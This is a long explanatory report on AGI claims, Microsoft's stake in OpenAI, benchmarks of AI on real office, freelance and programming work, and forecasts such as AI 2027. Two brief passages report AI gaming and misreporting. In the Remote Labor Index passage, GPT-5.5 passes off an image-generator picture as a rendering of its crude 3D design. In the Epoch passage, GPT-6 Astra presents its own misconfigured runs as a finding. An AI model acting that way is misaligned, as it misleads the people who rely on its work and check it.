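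Nadella said the labs had shown real progress and that it was good for somebody to take the risk, and he wasn't accusing them of dishonesty. He also said Microsoft had "a massive book of business with these chaps". Labs spend much of the money they raise on computing power, which Microsoft sells, and in the October 2025 deal OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of it. If investors lost faith in AGI, Microsoft could lose some of its largest customers.

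Microsoft also needs ordinary companies to buy AI, because it has spent so heavily on data centers. Patel told Nadella that the company's capital spending had roughly tripled in two years. In the February 2025 interview, Nadella had called AI workloads "manna from heaven" for the cloud business because they use so much computing power. Microsoft stood to profit most at that time if people believed that AI was enormously valuable but not yet AGI. Nadella told Patel something close to this, which is a good reason to check his claims against other evidence.

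In April 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, he worried in an internal email that OpenAI might do to Microsoft what Microsoft had done to IBM, according to The Next Web. IBM had let Microsoft, then a small supplier, write the operating system for its personal computer, and later lost its lead to Microsoft. He had no need to impress investors in that email, so it is better evidence than a podcast that he took the technology seriously. It shows that he thought AI could overturn his industry, but it doesn't show that he expected AGI.

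Microsoft had not yet earned back its investment in cash when the case came to trial. Quartz (2026) reports that one of its executives estimated its total revenue from the OpenAI relationship at about $9.5 billion, compared with more than $13 billion invested. Most of Microsoft's gain was in the value of its stake, which depends on what investors expect OpenAI to become.

### Does a motive make a claim wrong?

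A motive makes a statement weaker evidence, because the speaker might have made it even if it were false. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a new system falls short of AGI. A disinterested expert would say it falls short 90% of the time if that were true and 10% of the time if it were false. If that expert says so, your estimate should rise to 90%. Suppose instead that the speaker owns a license that AGI would cancel, and would say the same thing 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Your estimate should then rise only to about 54%. But it shouldn't fall below 50%, because the speaker's motive is no evidence that the system *is* AGI.

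The same reasoning applies to a lab that announces AGI while raising money. Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. For example, Altman admitted that GPT-4 did not transform the software business as he had expected, an admission that doesn't help him sell the next model.

Nadella complained of AGI hype while the clause was in force and called himself "AGI-pilled" seven months after it had gone. That change of tone doesn't prove that the contract shaped his views. AI had improved a great deal between the two remarks, which would be a good reason to take it more seriously. He was also still using 10% growth as his benchmark for AGI in June 2026, when the clause no longer threatened Microsoft. If he had adopted that test only to protect a license, he could have dropped it by then.

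He also had commercial interests in November 2026, when he made the later remarks. He had been asked about Anthropic's new office products, which compete with Microsoft's, and warned his questioner that "you are also going to somehow be some affiliate of Anthropic", according to the Verge report that Slashdot reproduces. Readers who discount his scepticism of 2025 because of the contract should therefore also discount his alarm of 2026.

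Outsiders can check many of the claims on both sides without trusting whoever made them:

| Claim | Who gains if people believe it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A lab has built AGI | The lab and its investors | Ask for its definition, then let outsiders test the system against it |
| A lab's AGI announcement is "benchmark hacking" | Microsoft, especially before October 2025 | Try the system on new problems and real work |
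| AI has not yet brought 10% growth | People who sell caution about AI | Look at national economic statistics |
| Labs will have revenue of $100 billion by 2027 or 2028 | The labs, and Microsoft as their supplier | Read their audited accounts when those years are over |

The contract's history is also fairly easy to check, except for the 2023 terms. The original agreement is a court exhibit. Microsoft and OpenAI bargained against each other over the October 2025 and April 2026 terms, and both companies published them. The claim that OpenAI considered declaring AGI early still depends on unnamed sources.

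## How much human work can AI do now?

AI can now do a large share of the individual tasks that office workers do, if someone describes the task clearly and supplies the files. It completes fewer whole projects, and in an organization's everyday work it still makes mistakes that would lead an employer to send the work back. Several groups have measured this by giving AI systems the kinds of work that people do for pay. Their results are better evidence about jobs than scores on math problems or puzzles.

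### Office tasks with clear instructions

The test that covers the most occupations is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, 30 for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a price quote in a spreadsheet. Experts compare the AI's work with a human professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

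When OpenAI published the first results in September 2025, the best models were approaching the quality of the professionals' work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the highest score had reached 74% by February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of the comparisons and tied 14%, so the experts preferred the human's work in about a quarter of cases. Companies have released much stronger models since then, so today's best score is probably higher.

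This doesn't mean that AI can do 74% of the work in those occupations. Each GDPval task comes with a full description and only the files it needs, and the AI submits its work once, without asking questions or getting feedback. Brand and Burnham also found that about 5% of the tasks have become easier with time. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still in the future, but a model with web access can now look up what happened.

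In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to the choice of occupations. They argue that AI's effects are very uneven and that many tasks are not worth the price of the most advanced models. Their own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks from fields where they expect better models to matter most, such as chip design, law and finance. This selection is sensible for comparing the newest models, but it makes GDPx a poor sample of human work as a whole, and GDPval is more representative.

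Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT collected a much larger sample for *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on over 6,000 tasks, which the researchers took from the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation. They tested whether AI suddenly masters a few kinds of task at a time or improves gradually at most of them, and found mainly gradual, broad improvement. If they are right, few desk jobs will escape AI's effects, but workers should usually see the change coming. However, their sample includes only text tasks that a language model could attempt, so they could not have found the jobs where AI has made no progress.

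Scores are lower when the AI has to work out which information matters. APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In one of them, the AI must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law. The relevant documents sit among files about another client and privacy laws from outside Europe. The best model scored 30% on the full test in February 2026. Having to find the relevant information may not be the only reason for the low score, because Mercor's experts also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI.

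### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI can deliver the finished product a client would hire a freelancer to make. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients through the website Upwork. The projects took an average of 29 hours and cost clients an average of about $600. They include a 3D model and animations of a set of earbuds, an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments, and designs for the interior of an apartment. The AI receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would consider its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

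The best AI agent passed 2.5% of the projects when the test came out. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026. By November its successor, Fable 5.2, had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's figures in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). That is about 99 of the 240 projects, up from six a year earlier. The next best models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each passed about 21%.

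Some of the improvement came from changes to the test setup. In the first round, the AI agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July, the Center for AI Safety was giving them up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. It had also added a second AI agent that criticized the work and sent it back for revision. The later scores are therefore a better guide to what a firm could get from AI today, but comparing them with the early scores is a poor way to measure progress in the models themselves.

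Failed projects also add to the cost. The July test allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. If a firm spent the full $150 each time and 15.8% of the projects succeeded, each acceptable one would cost about $950, more than the freelancer cost. At a success rate of 41.3%, each would cost about $360. The firm would still have to pay somebody to check which projects had succeeded.

AI cannot yet do that checking reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans passed only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of the design. Its 3D model was crude, so it used an image generator to make a picture that looked much better. To catch the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D file and compare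 it with the picture.

The projects are not typical of all remote work. The researchers chose ones that evaluators could judge by looking or listening, so design, video, audio and architecture make up much of the sample. Current models are weaker at images than at text, so the index may understate what AI can do for a lawyer or an accountant, whose work is mostly text and numbers.

### Everyday work inside an organization

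Employees also have to know how their organization does things. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, tested whether AI can do this, using its own staff's work, which includes planning research and designing graphics. It judged the AI's work by the standards it applies to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

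They point out that 65% is still a failure. If a report has 20 requirements and the AI meets 13, the draft may save an employee time, but somebody has to find and fix the seven it missed, which could take longer than writing the report from scratch. Some of the mistakes were hard to spot. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

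In November 2026 Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general AI capability. But the test hides progress, because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task after finding that Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that AI masters, scores could stay low even while AI takes over more of the institute's work.

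Few employers will publish their staff's work as a test, so other researchers simulate a workplace. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests agents on procedures in sales, marketing, operations, customer support, finance and human resources, using 47 real business tools. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* explains that a program checks whether the final records are correct, so a well-written but wrong answer earns nothing. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives November scores on a business automation test that appears to be AutomationBench. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 53.9%, and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%.

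The ORGWorld benchmark simulates nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities change and the agent must follow the organization's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Thirteen of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. General statements about what "AI" can do at work can therefore mislead, because a firm with the best model and a firm with an ordinary one would reach opposite conclusions.

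### Why the scores differ so much

In February 2026, someone could have cited Brand and Burnham's figures to argue either that AI did most professional work as well as people or that it could do almost none of it.

| Test | Average time for a person | What the AI receives | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | A clear task and only the files it needs | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | A clear task and many irrelevant files | 30% |
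| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | A client's brief and only the files it needs | 4% |

These scores differ partly because the benchmarks test different kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index is full of images, sound and animation, which models handle poorly. The grading also differs. GDPval's judges compare the AI's work with that of one human professional, who may also have made mistakes. In APEX-Agents, an AI grader checks the work against a list of correct facts, and a human expert might not score 100% on that either. Task length doesn't explain the scores, because AI did worse on APEX-Agents than on GDPval even though the APEX-Agents tasks were shorter.

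Two ways of grading the same test can rank models differently. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 met more of the written requirements than Opus 5.5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work. But Opus 5.5 ranked slightly higher when the graders compared the models' work directly. A manager with a checklist and a client who reads the whole document might disagree in the same way.

All three tests leave out context that employees take for granted. An AI's reply to a client who wants more time to pay may be well written but still wrong, if a partner has promised the client something else on the phone. Brand and Burnham expect that even an AI with very high scores on these tests would change how professionals work without replacing them. People would spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking.

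Errors can also compound over a long project. Suppose a project has 20 steps, a mistake in any one of them ruins the result, and the AI gets each step right 98% of the time. It will complete the project about 67% of the time (0.98 to the power of 20). If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it will succeed about 98% of the time. An AI that gets each step right about 83% of the time will finish 2.5% of 20-step projects, while one that gets each step right about 96% of the time will finish 41.3%. A fairly modest improvement at each step could therefore produce the sixteenfold increase on the Remote Labor Index.

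The calculation assumes that the AI never repairs its mistakes. If it repairs half of them, its reliability rises from 98% to 99% per step, and it completes about 82% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index was no lower on projects that take humans longer, which suggests that compounding errors are not the main problem, since they should make AI fail more often on longer projects. The finding is also a problem for forecasts based on time horizons, the lengths of task that an AI can complete. Hours may be a poor measure of how many steps the AI has to take. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they cannot reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

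### What happened when programmers used AI

Programmers adopted AI agents early, so there is evidence from their actual work as well as from tests. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Afterwards they believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

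METR's follow-up, which began later in 2025, gave different but less reliable results. In February 2026 METR reported that developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers about 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. The main difficulty was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do by hand. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so METR thought the real gain was likely larger than its estimates.

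Neither trial measured the agents of late 2026, but the first still gives good reason to be careful with testimonials, because the developers in it were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. Franzen repeats a testimonial from Joe Haddad, an engineer at the software company Vercel, who told Anthropic that his team had spent weeks on projects with other models, then finished them in a few days with Fable 5.2. He may well be right, since the difference between weeks and days is much harder to misjudge than a 20% difference, but Anthropic chose which users' comments to publish.

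The strongest examples from 2026 are rewrites of very large programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and Claude did the work in 11 days under the supervision of one engineer. That is nearly 50,000 lines a day, far more than anyone could read, so the engineer must have relied heavily on tests and other automatic checks. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025 and had an interest in the result.

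GitHub's rewrite of the software behind its Copilot agent took more human effort. According to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), one engineer led most of the work for about three and a half months with a team's support, and spent about $120,000 on AI. The rewrite produced more than 800,000 lines of new code. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) also mentions software migrations by the company's engineers that would not have been feasible without the new models.

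In these projects AI did in days or months what would have taken people years, and the claim that it is only good for small tasks is no longer tenable in programming. But rewrites suit AI unusually well, because the old program shows exactly what the new one has to do and engineers can run the two side by side to find mistakes. A developer who adds a new feature has no finished version to copy and must also satisfy the people who maintain the project. On FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a change is good enough to merge into a real open-source project, the November scores in Franzen's report are lower. Fable 5.2 led with 49.1%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%.

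Spending more on the AI did not always raise its score. Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task on FrontierCode at one of its middle settings and $44.70 at its highest. It scored lower at the highest setting than at the one just below it.

### Work away from the computer

All these tests concern work on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, if AGI means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He adds that computer use is only one part of most jobs, and his definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people.

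Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. They do well at driving and warehouse work but can do little of what nurses and repair workers do, even under controlled conditions. Robots and language models together can do at least some version of about 80% of all job tasks, measured by working time.

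That 80% is not the share of workers whom machines could replace, because jobs also include physical work. Robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, Anthropic expects that share to reach 10% in 40 years. AI could speed up the design and manufacture of robots, in which case past prices would be a poor guide to future ones. Until that happens, a hospital where AI did all of the nurses' paperwork would still need nearly as many nurses for everything else.

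### Is Suleyman's forecast on course?

Suleyman's forecast that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks covers only people who work at a computer, so the limits of robots aren't evidence against it. He named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff. He predicted the automation would happen between February and August 2027, so it is too early to say whether he was right. There is some evidence for each of the four occupations.

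| Occupation | Closest evidence so far | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 30% on APEX-Agents in February 2026, together with bankers and consultants | No separate or recent score for law; no negotiation or court work |
| Accountants | 53.9% on business automation, if the test was AutomationBench, which includes finance | Few tasks that depend on judgment about a particular client |
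| Project managers | 69.6% of simulated workdays on ORGWorld | Real colleagues, who may disagree or miss deadlines |
| Marketing staff | 41.3% of freelance projects, many of them in design and video | Choosing a strategy and finding out whether it sells |

GDPval adds some support for the first three, since its 44 occupations include lawyers, accountants and project managers. But the 74% is an average over all 44, and an AI could do much better in some occupations than in others.

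Scoring the forecast fairly requires defining "most tasks" in advance. It would be better to count working hours than tasks, because counting tasks would give a two-minute email the same weight as a two-day audit. In August 2027, researchers could take an ordinary week's work from a sample of people in each occupation and give an AI the same instructions, files and software. Experienced practitioners would then judge the results without knowing whether a person or the AI had produced them. If they accepted the AI's work without corrections for more than half of the hours in each of the four occupations, Suleyman would be right about what AI can do.

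He could plausibly pass that test. Fable 5.2 is only 22 projects short of passing half of the 240 in the Remote Labor Index, and there are nine months left for a better model to appear. Hinchcliffe estimates that the best score has doubled about every three months, although he warns against assuming that the pace will continue. Legal and accounting work also involves fewer of the images and animations that have held the models back. Epoch's results are the best reason for doubt, because no model met the standard there, and much of a lawyer's or project manager's work depends on context and judgment, as Epoch's does.

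"Fully automated" is a harder test, because it requires firms to have handed the work over. If a lawyer still reads every contract that the AI drafts, the firm has automated the drafting but not the whole task. Suleyman would be right in this sense only if, by August 2027, AI were doing more than half of the work in these occupations without a person redoing or approving each piece. That looks unlikely. Even Epoch's staff, who study AI for a living and have good reason to use it well, have only partly automated making basic charts, the one task they dropped from their test because AI could do it.

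## What did forecasts of rapid progress predict, and how have they fared?

Suleyman gave a date for the automation of office work but did not explain how he chose it. Other forecasters explain their reasoning, so outsiders can check the argument as well as the date. Most of them extend a trend in test results, write a scenario in which one development leads to the next, or collect the judgments of many people. So far, forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve at problems with checkable answers, especially in mathematics, and to overestimate how soon it would change ordinary companies. Few of their dates for AGI have passed yet.

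### METR's time horizons

The best-known trend is METR's time horizon, which rates an AI by the length of task it can complete. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, however long the AI takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

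P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), for example, gives METR's results for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a β of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would have a 36% chance of completing a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, or about four and a half hours. If the curve also held for very short tasks, GPT-5 would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, but the example shows that a model's 50% horizon is much longer than the tasks it can do as reliably as an employer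 expects.

An AI with a two-hour horizon can also have different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks need no background knowledge of a project, so METR compares them to work for a new hire or a freelancer. An AI with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

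The horizon has grown quickly. GPT-2, from 2019, could only complete tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, according to Understanding AI. In its January update, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days over the long run but every 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. From there, the horizon would reach about 20 hours by the end of 2026 on the slower trend, or about 115 hours, nearly three working weeks, on the faster one.

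Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, chose a figure near the low end in January 2026, with a median of 24 hours for the end of the year. Within weeks she thought that was too low (Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Nobody could score her original forecast precisely on the old tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

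METR's data are weakest for long tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested the effect of such uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forecast of how fast the horizon grows is therefore better supported than a claim that it has reached a particular number of hours.

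A steady doubling of time horizons may not mean steady progress, either. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

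In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) replaced much of METR's old test, adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but judgment lagged behind coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

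### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks so that it doesn't depend on one set of tasks. It assigns each model a single level of ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is a logistic function of α(C − D). Epoch can compare two models tested on different benchmarks through other models that were tested on both. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

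Epoch reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record score of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Extending that trend from GPT-5 would have given about 168 by November, so the trend again underestimated progress.

Progress had already accelerated once, around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found this acceleration in three of four measures. The fourth, based on WeirdML, fit a single straight line. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. Developers had not aimed their recent training at such conditions, which may be why progress there did not speed up.

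The index has no level that corresponds to AGI. It reflects only existing benchmarks. Its two top-ranked models both failed Epoch's test based on its own staff's work.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that this gap between tests and work invalidates the forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google released on how their own employees use AI. These put the 80% time horizon at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. An extrapolation from Epoch's index put the best 80% time horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Part of the difference comes from comparing different models, but the ratios are still 33 and 41 when Naam matches the models. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

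Naam's comparison also has problems. Employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, whereas METR mostly uses tasks that a person has completed, and he had almost no data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. But his result agrees with an earlier finding, reported in METR's *Notes*, that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. A time horizon is a reasonable guide to how fast AI is improving at well-specified problems, but not to how much of somebody's job AI can do today.

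### The "AI 2027" scenario

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain builds AI agents that write code and help its researchers run more experiments. Those experiments lead to better agents, which speed up the research again. In early 2026 AI makes the company's progress 50% faster. OpenBrain has an AI that programs better than its best engineers by March 2027, one that does research better than its best researchers by August, and superintelligence by the end of the year.

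The early, smaller predictions in AI 2027 mostly overestimated the pace of progress. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by about the middle of 2025, but a commenter on tdo's post noted that the best score in August was 75%. Another pointed out that the scenario projected an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was then 25 minutes, and correctly doubted that any model would reach four hours in time. In early 2026 the forecasters graded their own 2025 predictions and concluded that the measurable ones had come true at about 65% of the predicted pace.

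Other forecasters who expected a fast year made the same mistake. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen good arguments that 50% horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but he concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

In December 2025 the authors published a new model that put the full automation of coding several years later than their scenario had. By August 2026 they had also stopped relying mainly on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that nobody knows what horizon would let a company do without its programmers, or whether any finite one would. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers' work. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, then gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, meaning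 an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it.

Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates forward again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such AI would be AGI by almost any definition that leaves out physical work. Suleyman's forecast covered only most white-collar tasks, but its deadline was a few months earlier.

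### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

They changed their minds mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5 after METR had spent months inside Anthropic studying how much AI was accelerating the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the report's main conclusion, which is that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts the real world five months ahead of their 2025 scenario.

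A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out in steps:

1. AI improves because companies use more computing power and because they find better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, better methods have to arrive 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for doubt about the size of the speedup, she uses 2 to 3 times.
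2. Finding better methods takes both research labor and experiments, and AI does not supply more computers for the experiments. If the two matter equally, the increase in labor has to be the square of the increase in discoveries, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so after several months at the faster pace the figure has to be higher still. She suggests about 10 times.

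Anthropic's staff reported informally that internal models made them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But METR's trial in early 2025 showed that programmers can misjudge how AI affects their productivity. Cotra's result also depends on the second step. The required increase in labor would be larger than the square if experiments matter more than labor, and smaller if they matter less.

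Outsiders can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative. The public part, a rise in a version of Epoch's index, has another possible explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores on the index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credits AI agents with the first jump, because agents were poor in 2024. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did.

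If so, the acceleration is a single step up and need not continue. If METR is right, better AI will keep speeding up the search for better AI. The two explanations imply different scores for 2027, so the next year of results should help to tell them apart. Until then, *AI 2027*'s new AGI dates rest heavily on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. The dates range from early 2027 to mid-2028 depending on the method, but the methods are less independent than they look, because most start from Anthropic's figures or METR's reading of them.

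In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. To get new dates, they kept the model and discarded the simulated futures that didn't match METR's estimate. This is reasonable if only some of the model's settings are wrong, but if its structure is wrong, the remaining futures could be wrong too. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR had published a simpler model that predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, so forecasts made in the same year with two careful models differed by about five years.

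### Panels and surveys

Averaging many people's forecasts should cancel out some of their individual errors, but it can't remove the effect of the question's wording. For example, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in January 2024. They asked some of the researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median date for a 50% chance was 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the median was 2116.

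Taken literally, these answers conflict. Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first. Each person saw only one of the two questions, assigned at random, so no individual was inconsistent, and a difference between the groups can't easily explain the 69-year gap.

Several things may have contributed to the gap:

- The people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and then named one that machines would take over last. That drew their attention to the hardest cases. "Every task" may instead have brought to mind a long list of ordinary ones.
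- People may think of an occupation as including responsibility, trust and dealings with colleagues, which they forget when they picture separate tasks.
- Both questions asked about what would be feasible and told people to ignore adoption. It is harder to ignore when the question is about doctors or teachers, whom respondents know as people with employers, patients and pupils.

The survey is out of date because it was conducted in late 2023, before reasoning models existed. Its lesson that forecasts depend on how the question is worded still applies to every poll on AGI. Citing this same survey, one newspaper could report that AI researchers expect machines to replace us by 2047, and another could report 2116.

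The forecasting website Metaculus has a long-running question on when "general AI" will arrive. To count, a system must pass a long adversarial Turing test, answer difficult questions, write code and assemble a complicated model car. An AI that did all of the world's office work would fail if it couldn't control a robot well enough to build the car. In 2020 the median forecast was about 50 years away. By December 2024 it had fallen to 2031, and during 2025 it moved later, to about 2033. *AI 2027* also moved its dates back.

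Some of the panels' shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The experts put the probability at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. On the Brier score, a squared error that runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst), the experts scored 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95. If METR's estimate is right, Kokotajlo's August model scores at least 0.92 for its forecast about research speed, and it also put too little weight on fast progress.

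The Institute began a regular expert panel in 2025. In its first results that November, the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" future by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks, and a 28% chance to a slow one, in which AI is a useful assistant. Those forecasts aren't due yet, but AI reached one of the panel's milestones early. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to more or less master FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and GPT-6 Astra did so within ten months.

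### The record of laboratory heads and sceptics

The heads of AI laboratories usually give earlier dates than the panels do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. That was wrong for software as a whole, but it came true later inside the leading laboratories, where AI now writes most of the code. METR's *Notes* repeats Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI.

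Anthropic also told the US government that month to expect AI as able as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. That forecast has a few months left to come true. AI arguably meets the standard in mathematics, but a prizewinner's research also depends on choosing good questions, and AI did poorly at that in METR's November results.

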